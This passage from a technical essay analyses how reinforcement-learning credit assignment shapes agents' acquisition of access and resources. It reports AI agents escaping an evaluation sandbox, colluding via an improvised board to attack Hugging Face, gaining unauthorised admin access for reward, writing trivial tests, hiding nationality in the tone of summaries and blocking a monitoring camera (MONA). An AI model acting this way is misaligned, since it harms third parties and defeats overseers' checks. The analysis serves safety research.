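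| Explanation | Frequency during training | Success in re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| The act helped | Rises | Higher with the act |
| The act drifted in | Rises in some runs and falls in others | Same either way |
| The model learned it before reinforcement learning | Present from the start, then roughly level | Same either way |
| Updates for similar useful commands made it more likely | Rises with those commands | Same, or slightly lower with the act |
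| It was a rare sample that training never reinforced | Very low throughout | Could be higher, lower or the same |

An outside connection could help if it let the agent download something the sandbox blocked. Mining seems less likely to help code pass its tests, and it could slow the task by taking computing power.

Earlier training is a plausible source of the behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, ROME trained on about 300 billion tokens of episodes generated by stronger models, and on data that included system administration, which routinely involves opening remote connections. Gradient coupling could then have made an unneeded connection more likely as the agent learned to use similar commands well.

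Rare sampling can explain such episodes with even fewer assumptions. A model that opens such a connection once in 100,000 episodes would open about ten in a million episodes. Even if the connection raised the chance of success by 50 percentage points, the average push on a separate logit for it would be only 0.000005, which is 1/30,000 of the push on installing the package in the running example. A few alarming episodes therefore don't imply that training had begun to reinforce the act.

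These explanations can also apply at different stages. An act may first appear because the model learned it from text, then become common because it helps.

### Records that would decide between them

Counting rare acts takes many episodes. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 requires roughly 120,000 episodes at each checkpoint, which would produce about 12 occurrences at the lower rate and 24 at the higher. Researchers can use less compute by taking recorded contexts in which an agent performed the act and calculating how likely each checkpoint is to produce the same command. They should draw these contexts from several checkpoints, because contexts from a single checkpoint tend to make the act look most likely at that checkpoint.

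The rate per episode can also mislead if training makes agents work for longer, because it can rise even when the act is no more likely at any step. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of probing its surroundings at each step, it will do so at least once in 5 per cent of 50-step episodes and 39 per cent of 500-step episodes.

Success rates should come from re-runs, because an agent may try something unusual when it is already failing. ROME's training system had much of what such re-runs need. IPA looks for decisive chunks by comparing the agent's success rate when it starts just before a chunk with its rate when it starts just after. The team could apply the same comparison to a chunk that opened an unrequested connection. The sandbox software can also save a machine's state, but researchers would have to simulate the outside computer, both for safety and because the saved state doesn't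 include it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Because this was an evaluation, any reinforcement of similar behaviour must have happened in earlier training.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They didn't investigate earlier incidents in training, so their findings don't show how training credited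 such conduct.

An agent's stated purpose for an act is not enough to establish that the act helped. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that the scorer accepted as proof of success. They held back from using them because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. They reasoned that attacking Hugging Face would help them pass, but Wijk and colleagues understand that no such check existed, so the agents could have earned the reward without the attack.

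OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that rewards reinforced several kinds of unintended conduct in the training runs that produced the main model involved. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no function for setting it. The agent gained administrator access, changed the time and also earned a reward.

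In both cases, the acquired access contributed directly to the reward, so neither example shows an estimator crediting a useless act. Even a perfect estimate of the advantage could have favoured gaining access. The problem was that each task rewarded a result without excluding this way of reaching it.

OpenAI also searched the models' written reasoning for similar conduct. In one training run, agents probed infrastructure outside their task more and more often. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. These trends are closer to a record of how often the behaviour occurred, which the ROME account lacks. Reward may have reinforced the behaviour, but longer episodes or updates that reinforced similar, useful actions could also have contributed.

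OpenAI had trained the models to work together through an official tool. It believes that they generalised from this to communicating through improvised channels, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. If each agent earned rewards only for its own task, direct credit could more easily explain why agents asked for help than why they gave it, though they could have learned to do both from using the official tool.

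In this evaluation, it would also be misleading simply to compare the success rates of agents that used the message board and agents that didn't. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that used the board would have had a low success rate even if using it made no difference.

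OpenAI doesn't name the estimator it used or explain how it divided the reward among the steps of an episode. It gives no success rates from re-runs with the conduct forced or blocked. It plans to change what earns a reward in reinforcement learning, including through wider use of reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour, and when staff should intervene. It doesn't describe a change to credit assignment.

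The Decoder reports that METR has since called for investigations into whether developers can trace misbehaviour to the training runs that reinforced it. OpenAI has moved checkpoints from the affected model family into restricted storage. If these include checkpoints from throughout training, researchers could still find out when the behaviour became more likely by testing each one with the same prompts and step limits.

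## Whether better credit would reduce acquisition

With more accurate credit, training follows an action's true effect on the reward more closely. Whether an agent then acquires less depends on what its acquisitions do. Some are necessary for the task, some help in only a few tasks, some never help, and some harm other people without changing the reward.

### Acquisitions that help

A more precise estimator removes noise but leaves the average push towards installing the package at 0.15. The agent then learns to install it sooner and more reliably, just as agents in the key-to-door experiments learned to pick up a useful key.

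Now suppose the spare credential opens a remote service that one task in ten relies on. In those tasks, copying it raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8. In all other tasks, the chance is 0.5 either way. If the agent can't tell the tasks apart beforehand, copying raises the chance of success by an average of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The average push toward copying is then 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015, a tenth of the push toward installing the package.

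With a baseline of 0.5, a trajectory-wide estimator moves the logit up or down by 0.25 in each episode, but the average change is an increase of only 0.015. As a result, an update makes copying less likely 30 per cent of the time with a batch of eight episodes, 22 per cent with 128, and 0.3 per cent with 2,048. With λ = 0, a perfect critic's prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.53 after a copy and falls to 0.47 after a refusal. Every episode then raises the logit by exactly 0.015, so no averaging is needed.

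Many small batches together contain as much information as one large batch, so over a long run an agent will usually learn to use a benefit of this size anyway, though it may not learn to use a rarer one. If the credential helped in one task in a hundred, the average effect would be 0.006. In the earlier model of drift under GRPO, with α = 0.5 and one group of eight per update, in about 31 per cent of runs copying would fall to 10 per cent before it reached 90 per cent. With four groups per update, this would happen in about 4 per cent of runs, so less noise would leave more agents with the habit of copying credentials.

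If the agent can tell which tasks use the service, copying the credential has an effect of 0.6 in those tasks and zero in the rest. Accurate credit then teaches the agent to copy it where it helps but doesn't discourage copying elsewhere, because an agent that copies the credential in every task gets the same reward as one that copies it only when needed.

The habit of copying the credential can also spread through shared parameters to tasks that don't need it. If 30 per cent of the push in tasks that need the credential carries over, that adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.0045 to the push towards useless copying, averaged over all tasks, and nothing in the reward opposes it. Similarly, the agents that collected surplus keys had learned to do so from keys that helped.

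### A cost for each acquisition

If the credential never helps, exact credit for copying it is zero in every episode. That removes drift but doesn't reduce copying, so an agent that copies the credential 50 per cent of the time before training still does so afterwards.

On average, drift makes rare actions more common and common actions rarer. Preventing it would therefore reduce useless acquisitions that start out rare but preserve those that start out common.

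To give the agent a reason to stop, developers could subtract a small cost c from the reward for each acquisition. An acquisition that raises the chance of success by Δ then has a net effect of Δ − c, and the average push on its logit is

$$p(1-p)(\Delta-c)$$

| Acquisition | Change in success | Net effect, c = 0.02 | Net effect, c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package the task needs | +0.60 | +0.58 | +0.50 |
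| Credential useful in a tenth of tasks, which the agent can't identify | +0.06 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Credential that never helps | 0 | −0.02 | −0.10 |

The penalty discourages a useful acquisition only if it exceeds the benefit. At c = 0.10, the agent gives up the occasionally useful credential because it would incur the penalty in every task but benefit in only one of ten. If it could identify the tasks that need the credential, it would copy it only in those tasks, for a net gain of 0.50. In the example where the habit spreads, a penalty of about 0.02 would offset the spread at a copying rate of 50 per cent.

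Accurate credit reduces useless acquisition once acquisition carries a penalty. With a penalty of c = 0.02, the average push on useless copying is only −0.005. A trajectory-wide estimator needs about 10,000 episodes before this push is twice the estimator's typical random error, while with a perfect critic the penalty is visible in every episode. Even without noise, a small penalty reduces copying slowly. With α = 0.5, copying takes about 1,300 updates to fall from 50 to 10 per cent, and about 9,500 more to reach 1 per cent.

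GRPO distorts the comparison between cost and benefit by dividing by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group succeeds and only some include a copy, rewards differ only by the cost, and the division magnifies that difference, just as it magnifies GiGPO's discount. On tasks the agent has nearly mastered, this can discourage an acquisition whose benefit exceeds c. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem by omitting the division.

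### Harm that the reward leaves out

Suppose an agent reserves processors on a shared machine and delays other people's work. If the reservation doesn't change the agent's own chance of success, a perfect estimator gives it no credit or blame, just as it would for a harmless but useless action. If the extra processors raise the chance of success by 0.1, accurate credit reinforces the reservation.

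Credit assignment divides up the reward that developers have chosen, so it can't add a penalty that the reward doesn't include. A penalty for each acquisition would discourage reserving the processors, but it would apply equally to installing a harmless package. Developers could instead penalise the harm itself, if they can detect it. If a monitor catches 5 per cent of cases, a penalty of 1 lowers the average reward by only 0.05, too little to offset a gain of 0.1. The agent may also learn to cause the same harm in ways that the monitor misses.

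### Withholding later reward

Another approach is to stop later rewards from reaching earlier steps at all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. MONA trains each step on

$$r^{\text{MONA}}=r^I+r^A$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval of an overseer, a person or model that judges how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to judge this without seeing what the step led to.

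MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unintended way by taking several steps that only work together. The early steps of such a plan are setup actions. In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also credited earlier steps with later rewards.

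In the programming experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a problem, and another model scored them for validity and correctness. The first model then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The agent trained with MONA earned less training reward, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests. The paper plots results from ten runs of each method without giving exact scores.

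In another experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. The correct answers depended entirely on nationality, while income and expenses predicted them 70 per cent of the time. With a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. MONA scored about that. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher because the agent conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, that agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same.

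The third experiment used a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from the PPO data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The agent with ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. For MONA, the rates were 0 and 99.9 per cent. MONA also removed the behaviour from a policy that had always blocked the camera, so it can correct the exploit as well as keep agents from discovering it.

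### What MONA gives up

These results depend heavily on the approval, which in the grid experiment came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. An agent trained one step at a time could not learn the task without approval, and when the approval was very noisy, it needed credit from several later steps to perform well.

An overseer can also fail to recognise a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised experts but turned out to be brilliant. They prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the overseer's approval correctly reflects how well the expert would do from each resulting position. But they expect it to earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, and they don't recommend it for current systems.

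Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid with classifiers trained on examples. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails this often has little chance to exploit the camera, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

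David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said in an interview with Filan (2025) that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them. Filan proposed training a Go program using a strong amateur's evaluations as approval, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. That would measure the loss of performance in a game where the reward is clear.

### Less credit, not better credit

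Trivial tests helped the programming agent earn reward later, so ordinary reinforcement learning credited them correctly. MONA prevents the agent from learning to write them by excluding that later reward from their credit. For example, if trivial tests raise later reward by 0.30 and lower immediate reward by 0.01, their net credit is +0.29 under ordinary training and −0.01 under MONA.

The small loss of immediate reward, c, matters. Filan objected that trivial tests can be correct, so MONA might have no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably scored thorough ones slightly higher, and that this was probably the main reason the agent didn't learn to write trivial tests. That difference in score acts like c. Without it, only drift, shared parameters and the starting policy would affect how common trivial tests are under MONA, as with a useless acquisition.

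MONA's credit has the same form as a critic's at λ = 0, with the overseer's judgement replacing the critic's prediction. But a critic learns from outcomes, so a good one would learn that trivial tests lead to high reward and would credit them as soon as the agent writes them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the exact value of the reward-maximising policy, MONA also finds a reward-maximising policy, which will be a hack if hacking is the best way to earn reward.

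An experiment with the loan task supports this. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. Researchers also measure an action's true credit by finishing the episode with a fixed policy, so the more accurate measure restored the behaviour MONA was meant to prevent.

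MONA could reduce all four kinds of acquisition. It would reinforce installing the package only if the overseer saw why the task needed it. It would discourage acquiring a useless credential if the overseer slightly preferred leaving it alone, and reserving shared processors if the overseer objected to the delay. But the agent might also stop making useful acquisitions that the overseer didn't understand.

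### What different views of reward predict

Xu and colleagues, who developed TRIAGE, expect finer credit to remove harmful and redundant steps from successful episodes. They are right about steps that lower the chance of success, because training finds these sooner when there is less noise. But a step with no effect has a true advantage of zero, and TRIAGE gives it a fixed penalty, like c.

They also prove that the best correction for each type of step reduces the average squared error in its estimated advantage, but this doesn't guarantee a better update. In the directory-listing example, where copying does nothing, trajectory-wide advantages average +0.11 for copies and −0.11 for refusals. If the types were simply "copied" and "did not copy", the best correction would subtract 0.11 from copies and add 0.11 to refusals. The average push on copying was already zero, and the correction changes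 it to 0.16 × (−0.22) = −0.035. This discourages copying as strongly as a penalty of 0.22 would, even though the estimates are more accurate on average.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes the habits of thought behind an agent's behaviour and need not become the agent's goal. Rewarding a robot for putting away rubbish strengthens whatever leads it to recognise and pick up rubbish, but doesn't automatically teach it to want the reward. Turner originally wrote that policy-gradient training reinforces the computations that came before a reward, but later withdrew this as a general claim and revised the essay to say that training makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

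On this view, the reason an agent acquires something matters as much as the credit it receives for doing so. An agent might copy a credential because the task uses a remote service, or because it copies every credential it finds. If every training task uses a remote service, both habits earn the same credit, but they lead to different behaviour in tasks that don't use one.

Others argue that because training selects for high reward, it should favour any behaviour that causes high reward. Farquhar and colleagues make a related argument, showing that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to influence all later states and rewards. Turner replies that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. For example, if the goal is always the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward. Turner also points out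 that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness itself.

The table applies these views to the four kinds of acquisition.

| Acquisition | Finer credit removes bad steps | Reward shapes habits | Training selects what causes reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the task | More common | More common, and may spread to other tasks | More common |
| Useful in a few tasks | More common where it helps, less common elsewhere | More common, with its spread depending on why the agent does it | More common where it helps |
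| Never useful | Less common | May persist as part of a useful habit | No preference |
| Harmful, with no effect on reward | Less common only if the judge penalises it | May persist as part of a useful habit | No preference |

The policy-gradient formula supports parts of both the habit view and the selection view. An action's effect on reward determines the direction of the average update, which is consistent with the selection view. But the factor p(1 − p) means training barely reinforces an action the agent almost never tries.

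The loan experiment showed the same limit when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. Stating nationality openly would have increased the reward for the summary and helped with the later decision. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still left it unstated and conveyed it through tone. Reward explains why nationality influenced the decision, but the agent probably conveyed it this way because the model rarely mentioned nationality before training.

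Turner expects reward itself to be at most a secondary motive, but notes that the essay doesn't analyse how pretraining on text changes the starting point for reinforcement learning. A pretrained model already knows about tests, graders and scores. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so some language-model agents act on thoughts about how their work will be graded. If such thoughts lead to acquisitions that earn reward, more accurate credit will reinforce those acquisitions too.
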